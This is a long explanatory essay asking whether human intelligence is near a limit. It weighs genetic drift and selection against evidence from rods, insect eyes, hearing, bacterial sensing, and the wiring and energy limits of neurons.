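Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of gene variants. It happens because some people die young or have no children for reasons unrelated to their genes, and because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. A population of 10,000 has 20,000 copies of each gene. If half are one variant, drift typically moves that variant's frequency up or down by about 0.35 percentage points in a generation. A selection coefficient (*s*) of 1% would raise the frequency by 0.25 points,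 and a coefficient of 0.02% would raise it by only 0.005 points.

Selection pushes a variant's frequency in the same direction every generation, while random changes partly cancel out, so even a weak advantage can matter if it lasts long enough. But those random changes, known as genetic drift, may eliminate the variant before then.

The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealized population that would show the same random change as the real one. *An addendum on effective population size* puts human *N*ₑ at roughly 10,000, far below the number of people alive. One reason is that generations with few people lower *N*ₑ sharply. A population that spends nine generations at 100,000 and one at 1,000 has an *N*ₑ of only about 9,200, because so few people pass on their genes in the small generation.

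Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out how likely a variant is to spread until everyone has it. If each copy of the variant adds *s* to fitness and its present frequency is *p*, the probability is

*u* = (1 − e^(−4*N*ₑ*sp*))/(1 − e^(−4*N*ₑ*s*))

A new mutation in a population of 10,000 starts as one copy in 20,000. With *N*ₑ also at 10,000, the formula gives these results:

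| Advantage per copy (*s*) | Chance that a new mutation spreads to everyone | Chance for a variant already at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 50 | almost certain |
| 0.02% | 1 in 2,500 | 98% |
| 0.005% | 1 in 8,600 | 73% |
| 0.002% | 1 in 13,800 | 60% |
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |

Helpful mutations usually disappear soon after they arise, even when they give a 1% advantage. Further down the table, where the advantages are smaller, their chances of survival approach those of a mutation with no effect. The point where chance outweighs selection is called the drift barrier, and a common rule puts it at *s* = 1/(2*N*ₑ), or 0.005% here. *GTDrift* uses a threshold twice as high. The exact choice matters little, because selection weakens gradually as the advantage shrinks.

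### How weak variants move the average

Suppose one standard deviation of intelligence, or 15 IQ points, raised a forager's fitness by 1%. A variant that adds 0.02 standard deviations per copy would then have *s* = 0.0002, which is above the drift barrier. For the variant to go from a frequency of 10% to 90%, its odds must increase 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/0.0002, or about 22,000 generations. That is roughly 640,000 years, about a third of the time that human brains were growing.

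A variant that adds only 0.002 standard deviations has *s* = 0.00002, which is below the drift barrier, so mostly chance determines whether it spreads or disappears. Even without drift, it would need 220,000 generations, or more than six million years, to spread.

Average intelligence can still rise quickly when each variant barely changes in frequency. By the breeder's equation, a trait with a heritability of 0.5 and a selection differential of 0.01 standard deviations gains 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005 standard deviations, per generation. At that rate, the average rises by one standard deviation in 200 generations, or 5,800 years.

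The two results are consistent because thousands of variants shift at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 variants that each start at 50%, raising the typical frequency to 50.5% raises the average by one standard deviation.

Drift changes the frequency of each of these variants by about five percentage points in 200 generations, ten times as much as selection does. But about half of these random changes raise intelligence and half lower it, so together they typically shift the average by only 0.1 standard deviations. Even with an *N*ₑ of 1,000, the shift would be about 0.3. Selection can therefore reliably raise intelligence in a small population, even though drift largely determines what happens to each variant.

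The same reasoning mostly removes an older limit on the speed of evolution. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that a species could replace one variant with another only about once in 300 generations, because each replacement requires many carriers of the old variant to die or leave fewer children. At that rate, human ancestors could have made about 230 replacements in two million years. But one person who leaves no children removes thousands of copies of unfavourable variants from the population at once, and a trait's average can rise by several standard deviations before any single replacement is complete.

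Selection of this strength would be very hard to detect. If couples raised two children on average and the number otherwise varied by luck, a 1% advantage per standard deviation of intelligence would give a correlation of only 0.014 between intelligence and number of children. Researchers would need records of about 40,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it, far more than any study of foragers could collect. So they cannot confirm or rule out such selection by counting the children of living hunter-gatherers.

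Genetic drift can explain the present average level of human intelligence only if extra intelligence had almost no net effect on fitness. Over two million years, or about 69,000 generations, drift alone would typically move the average by about 1.9 standard deviations if heritability stayed at 0.5. Steady selection would move it further than that if one standard deviation of intelligence changed fitness by more than about 0.005%. The net effect could have been smaller than this if the benefits and drawbacks of extra intelligence nearly cancelled, but then the drawbacks would need explaining.

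### Time or population size

In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, David Reich argued that time, not population size, limited recent human evolution. Dwarkesh Patel had asked whether selection intensified in the Bronze Age because the human population, perhaps 50 million by 3000 BC, had become large enough for selection to act on weak advantages. Reich thought this unlikely. The advantages his team could measure were about 0.5% or more, and these spread in a population of 1,000 almost as reliably as in one of millions. Advantages that selection can act on only in a large population are around one part in 10,000 or 100,000. They would take about 10,000 or 100,000 generations to spread, so they could not explain changes in the last few thousand years.

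This answers Patel's question well, though it applies to variants one at a time. Thousands of variants with advantages of one part in 10,000 could change the average greatly within a few thousand years, as in the example above. But they would do so in a small population too, so Reich's conclusion still holds. He also said that human populations already contain enough variation in complex traits to reach a new optimum within hundreds or thousands of years.

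Over the two million years of brain growth, time and population size set nearly the same lower limit on the advantage a single variant needed to spread by selection. A variant needed an advantage of at least 0.0064% to go from a frequency of 10% to 90% in 69,000 generations, and the drift barrier for an *N*ₑ of 10,000 is 0.005%. In a population ten times as large, selection could have acted on weaker variants, but most of them would not have had enough time to spread. If only the time had been ten times as long, drift would still have determined whether those weaker variants spread.

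Population size matters much more when adaptation depends on one particular mutation. Reich said that the wait in a population of 10,000 might be dozens or hundreds of generations, which is realistic only if any of many different mutations would suffice. With about 70 new mutations per person and three billion DNA letters, any given letter mutates in such a population about once in 4,300 generations. If the mutation brings a 1% advantage, it has only a one in 50 chance of spreading each time it occurs, so the expected wait is over 200,000 generations, or about six million years. The wait would be a tenth as long in a population ten times as large.

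John Hawks and his colleagues argued in 2007 that population growth had sped up human evolution by supplying more new mutations. Hawks also points to changing environments. Long before farming, people who moved into new regions had to adapt to different sunlight, altitude and dryness.

Human intelligence probably did not depend on a single key mutation that swept through the species in recent prehistory. Such a sweep would leave a place in the genome where nearly everyone alive shares a recent ancestor. Reich described a 2016 search for shared ancestors from the last 100,000 or 200,000 years, in which his team found none more recent than 400,000 to 500,000 years ago. Beads, representational art and faster changes in tools appeared between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, so either no important genetic change contributed to them or the change consisted of small shifts in the frequencies of many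 variants.

A study of language also finds a single decisive mutation unlikely. Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick had proposed that one mutation gave humans the ability to combine words into larger and larger units, and that there was too little time for several. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) tested this by multiplying the probability that a mutation of a given benefit occurs by Kimura's formula for the probability that it spreads. A mutation that doubled fitness would spread easily but would be so rare that a series of smaller ones was much more likely to produce the same gain. Several of these smaller mutations could also spread at the same time.

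In almost all of their simulations, at least one of the smaller mutations still raised fitness by 10 to 40%. The researchers had to estimate how often such mutations occur from a small set of experiments on viruses, so the exact sizes mean little for humans. Mutations that strong would have left the kind of trace that Reich's team looked for, unless they spread more than 400,000 years ago.

### Lynch's theory of imperfection

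The biologist Michael Lynch gives population size a larger role. In his view, selection refines every trait until further improvements are too slight to overcome drift. According to the summary of his talk *Drift, Mutation, and the Origin of Cellular Features*, "the limits to perfection are defined by the power of random genetic drift". Drift is stronger in small populations, so species with small populations should be less refined than species with large ones, even under the same selection.

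His best evidence comes from mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA. But each improvement prevents only a few mutations, and in a small population the benefit may be too slight for selection to favour. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, cite about 100 estimates showing that mutation rates fall strongly as *N*ₑ increases. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude higher in vertebrates than in single-celled relatives with huge populations, but it is unclear whether the theory explains the differences among mammals.

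*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* argues that mutation rates are not at the drift barrier. The mutation rate per generation is over 3,000 times the estimated barrier in baker's yeast and more than 100 times in fruit flies. If selection could have lowered these rates and did not, some other force must be keeping them high.

In response to a similar argument based on yeast, Lynch and Menor say that a trait need not sit exactly at the barrier, since it can wander for long periods in the range where selection is weak. They add that locating a barrier precisely requires knowing how mutations affect fitness, how often they help or harm, and which ones are inherited together. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, and a gap of several thousandfold is a lot to attribute to wandering and uncertain estimates.

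The theory predicts that the brain has many tiny flaws. Suppose there are 10,000 places in the genome where the better version adds 0.002 standard deviations of intelligence per copy, with *s* = 0.00002 as before. By Kimura's formula, a mutation to the better version is 2.2 times as likely to spread as a mutation back to the worse one. If both mutations are equally common, the better version will in the long run be established at about 69% of these places. The other 31% would leave people 12 standard deviations below the best combination, if the effects kept adding up that far. With an *N*ₑ of 100,000, the better version would be established at over 99.9% of the places.

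This balance takes tens of millions of generations to reach, so it is more relevant to the proteins and cells that human brains share with those of other mammals than to anything that evolved in the last two million years. It might explain why neurons are not quite as good as they could be, but not why selection stopped acting on the variation that people already have.

Lynch and Menor also show that a population can remain below an optimum indefinitely. If mutation alone would produce a lower average trait value than selection favours, the average settles between the two. The gap between the average and the optimum is widest when selection is weak, populations are small and many variants are inherited as a block. Selection is less efficient in their simulated organisms than in humans because the organisms do not mix their genes, so the size of the gap in their model is a poor guide to its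 size in humans.

Small populations did not stop human ancestors from becoming more intelligent than other apes. Species with large populations are not generally more intelligent either. Mice, for example, far outnumber chimpanzees. These animals differ too much in body size and way of life for a fair test, but the comparison suggests that population size is not the main influence on intelligence.

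Harmful mutations probably hold average intelligence down a little further. Each person is born with an estimated two to ten new ones. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025) ran simulations in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, and found that the need to offset these mutations slowed adaptation by about 13 to 55%. In *Our robust intellect*, Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus thought that a heavy burden of such mutations might limit how complex a brain can be, but they saw no reason to expect a continuing decline in intelligence.

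### Barely smart enough for civilization

Lack of time could also explain the human level if civilization began almost as soon as some species was able to start it, leaving little time since for intelligence to rise further. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that humans are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilization than to the most intelligent species that biology allows. *How minimal is our intelligence?* examines Gwern's related claim that people find the problems of civilization hard, and that a species that could solve them easily would probably have built a civilization earlier.

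The argument assumes that civilization requires a minimum level of intelligence and that our ancestors approached that level gradually. It also assumes that once they passed it, civilization followed in far less time than evolution needs to raise intelligence much further.

Reich's "long fuse" account makes the last assumption doubtful. Almost everyone alive descends largely from a population that lived around 70,000 years ago. Its descendants had reached New Guinea by about 40,000 years ago and the Americas by about 15,000 years ago, yet none of them farmed until the last 12,000 years. Then many groups began farming, some without any contact with the others. People in Mexico later built the city of Teotihuacán without metal tools, wheels or draught animals. These populations are very unlikely to have all crossed the same threshold of intelligence independently within a few thousand years,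 so their common ancestors had probably crossed it already.

The first farms appeared about 58,000 years, or 2,000 generations, after that common population. Over the whole fossil record, brain size grew by about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, intelligence would have risen by about 0.2 standard deviations, or three IQ points, before farming began, and humans would still be close to the minimum. At 0.005 standard deviations per generation, it would have risen by 10 standard deviations. The argument therefore works only if intelligence was evolving very slowly for some reason other than a lack of useful genetic variation.

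Climate is the usual explanation for the delay. The last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago. Reich finds it hard to believe that we live in such a special time, but says the experts he has asked agree that the climate since then has been unusually stable by the standards of the past two million years. *How minimal is our intelligence?* adds that a city needs food that will last through bad years. Cereals keep much longer than most plant foods, and the Fertile Crescent in the Middle East had an exceptional variety of them. People also had to develop storage. The first stone pits for grain date from about 9500 BC, and by 6000 BC people had buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat for four years or more.

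The best objection to the climate explanation is that nobody seems to have farmed during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, even though it lasted longer than the time from the first farms to the present. According to the essay, this was because people originally depended on fish for a fatty acid that the growing brain needs, which kept them near the lakes and rivers of central Africa until a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let them make the fatty acid from other foods.

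The fossil evidence contradicts this. *Homo sapiens* lived in Morocco about 300,000 years ago and in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, so people could already live far from central Africa. They may not have farmed in the earlier warm period because it was less stable than the present one, because there were too few people with too little accumulated knowledge, or because people were less intelligent. The absence of farms doesn't show which explanation is correct.

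The essay also suggests that average intelligence could rise within a few generations once food became plentiful, producing something like the Flynn effect. Selection of the strength considered here is far too slow for that. In many countries, the Flynn effect raised scores by about three IQ points a decade, more than 100 times as fast as 0.005 standard deviations per generation.

Bostrom's suggestion is more convincing as an argument against a ceiling than as an explanation of why intelligence stopped rising. If humans were as intelligent as biology allows, it would be a coincidence that this maximum was only just above the level needed to start a civilization. The coincidence is less striking if people had the ability for tens of thousands of years before the climate let them use it, since they might then be well above the minimum. But planting wheat or building a city doesn't seem to require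 the greatest possible intelligence. A late start for civilization also doesn't explain why average intelligence was not higher when farming began, because *Homo sapiens* had already existed for some 10,000 generations, during which even weak selection could have raised it.

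## Senses that have reached physical limits

A trait can also stop improving because physics allows nothing much better. To show this, researchers must calculate the limit, measure how well the animal performs, and find only a small gap between the two. They have done this for parts of several senses, which gives a standard for judging the claim that human thinking is near a ceiling.

### Counting photons

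Light comes in packets called photons, and no eye can respond to less than one. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne tested how close people come to that limit by showing very brief, dim flashes to observers whose eyes had adapted to the dark. According to *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a review of this work and later research, the four main observers saw a flash 60% of the time when between 48 and 148 photons reached the front of the eye. Most of those photons never registered, and Hecht and his colleagues concluded that seeing a flash took only about five to seven photons in the rods, the receptors for dim light.

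Part of the evidence was how steeply detection rose with brightness. The number of photons the rods catch varies by chance from flash to flash. Suppose people see a certain flash half the time. They would see a flash twice as bright 75% of the time if one photon were enough, and about 97% of the time if seeing took six.

The flash fell on about 240 rods. When six photons land at random among that many rods, the chance that any rod catches two is only about 6%, so individual rods must have been responding to single photons. Electrical recordings from rods later confirmed this.

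Seeing a flash takes several photons because rods also send false signals. Heat sets off a primate rod about once every three minutes. A rod contains about 100 million molecules of the light-absorbing pigment rhodopsin, so each molecule must misfire only about once in 500 years. But 240 rods together produce about 1.4 false signals a second. A rod's response lasts roughly a fifth of a second, so an observer who reported a flash whenever one rod fired would be wrong in about a quarter of intervals of that length. Waiting for several signals at once avoids nearly all of these mistakes.

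A single photon might still be faintly detectable. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used a light source that creates photons in pairs. A camera detected one photon while the other went towards the eye, which let the researchers identify the trials in which exactly one photon was sent. Three young men had to say which of two moments, 0.8 seconds apart, had contained the photon. Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 met the single-photon condition, and the men were right in 51.6% of those, where guessing would give 50% (*P* = 0.0545). When they felt most confident, they were right 60% of the time (*P* = 0.001).

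The low overall score is roughly what physics predicts. The researchers estimated that only 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina, so even an observer with no noise would have scored about 53%. But the evidence is weak. No individual subject's results were significant, and the men scored 50.5% on trials where the camera detected nothing, though nearly all of those trials contained no photon. They did best within ten seconds of an earlier photon, and after longer gaps their overall score was not significantly better than chance. On an ordinary test, the same men needed about 73 photons to reach the eye to choose correctly 75% of the time.

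The argument that evolution has reached a physical limit is much stronger for rods than for the visual system as a whole. A rod can respond to a single photon, but an eye that lost fewer photons on the way to the rods could detect dimmer flashes.

### Lenses and the spacing of receptors

Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, limits how sharp vision can be. A smaller opening blurs the image more. By a standard rule, Rayleigh's criterion, an eye can just separate two points of light when the angle between them is 1.22*λ*/*d*, where *λ* is the wavelength and *d* the width of the pupil. *Resolution*, part of an online textbook, gives the pupil's width in bright daylight as about 2 millimetres, so the smallest angle for green light is about 1.15 arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree.

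The retina can register two points as separate only if a more dimly lit receptor lies between two brighter ones, so its receptors should be no more than about 0.58 arcminutes apart. The cones at the centre of the human retina, which handle daylight vision, are about 0.5 arcminutes apart. Packing them more tightly would add almost no detail unless the pupil and lens also improved. Eagles have wider pupils and finer receptors, and can see detail more than twice as fine.

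Diffraction is a worse problem for insects, as *The design of compound eyes* (2010) explains, because each of the many lenses in a compound eye is so small. The physiologist Horace Barlow worked out the consequences in 1952. If lenses of width *D* cover an eye of radius *R*, neighbouring lenses point *D*/*R* radians apart, so smaller lenses sample the scene more finely. But each lens also blurs its view by about *λ*/*D*, which is worse for small lenses. A simple measure of the total blur is

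(*D*/*R*)² + (*λ*/*D*)²

which is lowest when *D* = √(*λR*). In the sharpest part of a worker honeybee's eye, *R* is about 0.9 millimetres, so the best lens for light of 0.5 micrometres would be 21 micrometres wide. The real ones are 25.

That measurement comes from a table in Heras and Laughlin (2026), *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, which also shows that many insects fit the rule less well. Under the rule, a fruit fly's lenses would be about 10 micrometres wide, but they are 16.5. Among 12 eye regions from seven species of fly, only the forward-facing part of a small robber fly's eye came close to the diffraction limit. Wider lenses collect more light, which helps an insect that is active at dusk or turns quickly in flight.

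Heras and Laughlin also found that many eye designs perform almost as well as the best one. In one of their models, changing the length of the light receptors threefold, or the width of the lenses by 40%, reduced the information the eye could capture by less than 5%. Selection only weakly favors a perfect design over one that does almost as well.

Even an insect eye at Barlow's optimum is far from the best possible eye, because the physical limit it has reached applies only to compound eyes. By Barlow's rule, a compound eye that resolved one arcminute in every direction would need lenses 1.7 millimetres wide and would be almost 12 metres across. A human eye resolves one arcminute at the centre of its gaze with one lens and a diameter of 2.4 centimetres.

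### Hearing and thermal noise

People hear best between about 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, where the quietest audible sound has a pressure of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ pascals. In *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025) report that such a sound moves the eardrum by about a picometre, a hundredth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

Air molecules also strike the eardrum at random, and this thermal noise could drown out a faint sound. Harrison (2009), in *Sivian and White revisited*, calculated the pressure of this noise as 1 × 10⁻⁵ pascals between 1,900 and 13,400 hertz. An older formula by Sivian and White gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ pascals, which is exactly the threshold of hearing.

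This match overstates how close hearing comes to the limit set by noise in the air, because the ear separates sounds into narrow bands of frequency, and noise in other bands does little to hide a tone. In a band 400 hertz wide around 3,000 hertz, Sivian and White's formula puts the noise pressure at only 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ pascals, about an eighteenth of the hearing threshold. Noise in the air is therefore probably not what stops people from hearing fainter tones at that pitch.

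Noise inside the ear is a better candidate for a physical limit. Sound bends bundles of tiny bristles on the ear's hair cells, and heat shakes the same bundles. If a bundle has stiffness *κ*, its average thermal energy is ½*κx*² = ½*kT*, where *x* is the typical displacement, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. *The physics of hearing* (2014) gives a stiffness of about 500 micronewtons per metre, which implies a jitter of 3 nanometres, in agreement with measurements. Physics World describes early estimates that the quietest audible sounds would move the membrane beneath the hair cells by less than a thirtieth of that distance.

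The ear copes with thermal noise by amplifying faint vibrations and averaging over many cells and cycles. Bergevin and colleagues estimate that a threshold tone at 3,000 hertz delivers only about 4*kT* of energy per cycle, but about 2,000*kT* over the fifth of a second that the ear may need to detect it. *The physics of hearing* cites classic experiments that put the total at only a few tens of *kT*. Hearing clearly operates close to thermal noise, but these estimates differ widely, and nobody has measured the remaining gap as precisely as for rods. Bergevin and colleagues consider it unclear whether the ear detects signals below the noise, as is popularly claimed.

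### Bacteria fall short

For decades, bacteria's ability to sense food also seemed to be at its physical limit. *E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of food is rising, it delays the next tumble. To do this, it has to detect small changes in concentration even though molecules reach it at random.

Berg and Purcell (1977), in *Physics of Chemoreception*, calculated how accurately a cell could do so. A cell of size *a*, in a concentration *c*, has about *N* = *ca*³ molecules in its immediate surroundings, and a random count of *N* has a typical error of √*N*. Diffusion at rate *D* replaces these molecules every *a*²/*D* seconds, so in time *T* the cell can make about *TD*/*a*² separate counts. Leaving out constants, the relative error is

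*δc*/*c* ≈ 1/√(*DacT*)

In a weak solution of the amino acid aspartate, with 600 molecules per cubic micrometre and a diffusion coefficient *D* of 800 square micrometres per second, a cell one micrometre across that counted molecules perfectly would measure the concentration with an error of about 0.14% after one second. If the concentration rises by 10% per millimetre, it changes by 0.15% over a run of 15 micrometres, which a perfect counter could only just detect. Since *E. coli* does navigate such gradients, Berg and Purcell concluded that its machinery is nearly optimal.

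*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) measured how far real cells fall short of the calculated limit. The researchers tracked swimming cells and used fluorescent proteins in stationary cells to follow the enzyme signal that controls tumbling. In shallow gradients, the signal carried at most about 1.4% of the information available from arriving molecules. In steeper gradients it carried up to 10%, mainly because even a poor sensor does fairly well there. Noise in the cell's own chemistry was far larger than noise from the random arrival of molecules. The study appeared in *Nature Physics* in January 2026.

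An earlier study estimated that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about six of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues reply that the study assumed cells make a fresh estimate every 0.1 seconds, although the useful signal lasts about 0.45 seconds. Precision in measuring a change improves with the cube of the measuring time, so the true limit is about 90 times further away than the earlier study calculated.

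Losing 99% of the information does surprisingly little harm. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, notes that in simulations an ideal cell climbed gradients only a few times faster than a real one. He cautions that the result depends mostly on information theory and needs testing in more detailed simulations. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that better sensing may take too much energy, or make it harder to work across a wide range of concentrations. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026) describes another trade-off, between amplifying a signal strongly and responding to it quickly.

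### Why some senses get so close

Senses are most likely to reach a physical limit when performance has a simple measure, selection favours improvement for a very long time, and small steps can lead all the way to the limit. Rods meet all three conditions. For an animal that is active at night, catching more photons with fewer false signals is nearly always better. Vertebrates have had eyes for about 500 million years, and the problem of seeing in the dark has stayed the same throughout.

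The improvements could also come gradually. The part of rhodopsin that absorbs light misfires about 1,000 times as often in detergent as it does inside a rod, where the surrounding protein holds it steady. Without that protein, each rod would send at least six false signals a second. Any mutation that steadied the molecule slightly would have made night vision slightly better. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a whole eye could also evolve gradually, from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to an eye with a lens in 1,829 steps of 1% each, within 400,000 generations.

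A fairly simple task, an immense population and a very long history are not enough to bring a sense to its physical limit. *E. coli* has all three, yet its sensing is far from the limit. For selection to favor the next improvement, it must also add more to fitness than it takes away.

Human senses are less capable than they could be for the same reason. People have about 400 working genes for smell receptors, while mice have about 1,100, and human DNA still contains hundreds of broken receptor genes that worked in our ancestors. Most birds have four kinds of cone, compared with our three, and can see ultraviolet light. The Panda's Thumb's *Damnedest eye I have ever seen* (2019) describes a deep-sea fish whose rods contain several different pigments, so it may see colours where people would see only grey. Mice pack their rods more than twice as densely as people do, and cats have a mirror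 behind the retina that reflects light back through the rods, giving them a second chance to absorb it. Vertebrate tissue can support all these abilities, but our ancestors, who were mostly active by day, presumably gained too little from them.

### The comparison with reasoning

Nobody has derived a limit on reasoning comparable to the single-photon limit on vision. Reasoning also has no single measure of success, because planning a hunt, winning an argument and proving a theorem require different things. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how close people are to the best possible reasoning.

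Researchers can compare human reasoning with a known limit for a few narrow problems. Computers have worked out perfect play in chess endings with very few pieces. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a king and queen against a king and rook, which a computer defended perfectly. He could have won in 31 moves, but he failed to win within the 50 that the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the 50th move. His play fell short of the known limit, though in a skill that selection never favoured.

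Reasoning has also had much less time to evolve. Human ancestors' brains grew over about two million years, 0.4% of the time that vertebrates have had eyes. Selection also seems to have changed direction more, since the genetic scores that rose in ancient West Eurasia are now falling in Iceland. Human reasoning is therefore unlikely to be as close to a physical limit as a rod cell is.

The lack of a known physical limit on reasoning is only moderate support for the idea that minds could be much better than ours. A limit could be close without anyone knowing. In 1850 nobody could have calculated the limit on night vision, because nobody knew about photons, but the eye's rod cells had already reached it. Reasoning also depends on neurons, memory and learning, which selection had been refining for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed, so some of these components may be near their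 limits even if reasoning as a whole is not.

A larger system may still be able to improve when one of its components has reached a limit. A telescope with a lens 100 millimetres wide gathers about 200 times as much light as a fully open human pupil, so it lets people see stars too faint for the naked eye, even though their rods are no more sensitive.

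## Limits set by neurons

Neurons might have a physical limit, as rod cells do, even though reasoning itself has no known one. If neurons were already as fast, small and energy-efficient as living tissue allows, every animal that thinks with them would face the same constraints. Researchers have calculated limits on the speed of nerve signals, the width of nerve fibres, the useful size of a brain and the energy it needs. Human brains are close to some of these limits and very far from others.

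### Speed and wiring

A neuron sends brief pulses of voltage, or spikes, along a fibre called an axon. Spikes travel at roughly 1 to 100 metres a second, so crossing 10 centimetres of brain takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. Signals in computer wires travel at about half the speed of light, according to *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong. At that speed, they cover the same distance in less than a billionth of a second.

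Faster axons have to be thicker. In a bare axon, speed rises roughly with the square root of width, so doubling the speed takes four times the width and 16 times the volume. Many long axons are insulated with a fatty layer called myelin, which makes speed rise about in proportion to width, so doubling their speed takes four times the volume.

*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates that the largest network in which every neuron could connect directly to every other is about the size of a cortical column, a cluster of neurons about half a millimetre wide. This assumes that neurons can tolerate delays of only about a millisecond.

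The problem gets worse as a brain grows. Suppose white matter, the tissue made up of long insulated axons, fills a third of a brain, and an engineer wants *n* times as many neurons without any signal arriving later. In a larger brain each axon must be longer, so it must also be faster, and therefore thicker by the same factor. Its volume then grows as fast as the volume of the whole brain. If the brain becomes *v* times as large,

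*v* = ⅔*n* + ⅓*nv*

A brain with twice as many neurons has to be four times as large (*v* = 4). For three times as many, the equation has no solution, because the white matter alone would fill the brain.

Real brains avoid this problem by letting many signals arrive late and connecting each region to a smaller share of the others. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites measurements showing that the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, while thin uninsulated ones take much longer. He estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, enough for a signal to travel between any two modules in about two steps. Larger brains also tend to have more specialized regions, which do more of their work locally.

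### How small a neuron can be

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are noisier. Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins that open to let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Heat makes these channels open at random, which has little effect in a wide axon when only one opens. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* explains that thin axons have fewer channels and higher electrical resistance, so each opening changes the voltage more. By the standard formula for a long cable, halving an axon's width makes one channel's effect about 2.8 times as large.

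Below a certain width, random openings of ion channels set off so many false spikes that the axon is useless for communication. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* reports that this limit lies at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest axons found are about 0.1 micrometres wide, so evolution has reached the calculated limit, as it has in rod cells. Many other axons are several times wider because wider axons carry signals faster.

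The main body of a neuron also has a minimum practical size. In the simulations of *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired more than 10 false spikes a second, and those under 2 micrometres fired about 30. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few spikes a second, so the false ones would outnumber the real ones. Such small compartments also seemed to lack room for the mitochondria needed to power their spikes.

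### Hofman's largest useful brain

Hofman used the growth of wiring to estimate how large a human-type brain could usefully become. Across monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, grows almost in proportion to the whole brain. White matter, which contains the wiring, grows faster. It makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans, and on the same trend it would make up about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain.

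If the cortex and its wiring keep taking up a larger share of the brain as it grows, they eventually leave no room for anything else, including the cerebellum and brainstem. In Hofman's model, the space left for these parts is greatest when the brain reaches about 3,500 cm³, roughly two and a half times the present human size, and falls to zero at about 8,750 cm³. Hofman takes the first figure as the size at which processing power peaks and the second as an absolute limit.

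The model keeps the brain's design fixed and extends a trend far beyond the largest living primate brain. It also puts the limit on processing power at the point where the other parts of the brain stop growing, which is a guess about how brains work. Elephants have brains of almost five kilograms, so nervous tissue can function at that size, although most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum.

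Hofman also reports a 1995 estimate by Peter Cochrane and two colleagues, who modelled processing power directly. They balanced the number of connections against the delays in longer axons and found that processing power would peak at about twice the brain's present volume. The human brain's processing power was 20 to 30% below that peak, so doubling its size would increase processing by only 25 to 43%. They calculated that heat and energy supply would not make a larger brain physically impossible until it was at least ten times the present size.

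Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. His figures support only the weaker conclusion that enlarging the present design would bring diminishing returns. They don't explain why brain size stopped increasing at about 1,350 cm³, since both models put the optimum at twice that or more. A better explanation is that a child with a larger brain would be harder to feed and raise. Neither estimate covers a change of design, such as packing neurons as densely as in bird brains.

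### Energy and the cost of a signal

The case that brains are near an optimum is stronger for energy than for size. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and others have argued that because brains use so much of the body's energy, selection must have made them economical. *Making BREAD* cites as evidence that brains connect mostly nearby neurons, which saves wiring, and that their long insulated axons use little energy because they have few ion channels. *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network* adds that brains use sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active at a time.

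These features show that selection favoured economy, but not how close it came to the best possible result. The spike allows a more exact test. Sodium flows into the cell to raise the voltage, then potassium flows out to lower it. If both flow at once, their effects on the voltage partly cancel, and the cell must use extra energy to pump the ions back.

In the giant axon of the squid, where biologists first worked out this mechanism, spikes are only 25% efficient. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* reports an efficiency of about 80% for certain neurons in the mouse cortex, so perfect timing would save only another fifth of the energy. The same paper calculates that a cortex with these spikes could support an average of 6.8 spikes a second per neuron on its energy supply, compared with 4 if its spikes were like the squid's.

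Physics allows signals that use far less energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *kT* is a measure of thermal energy. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that this minimum is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

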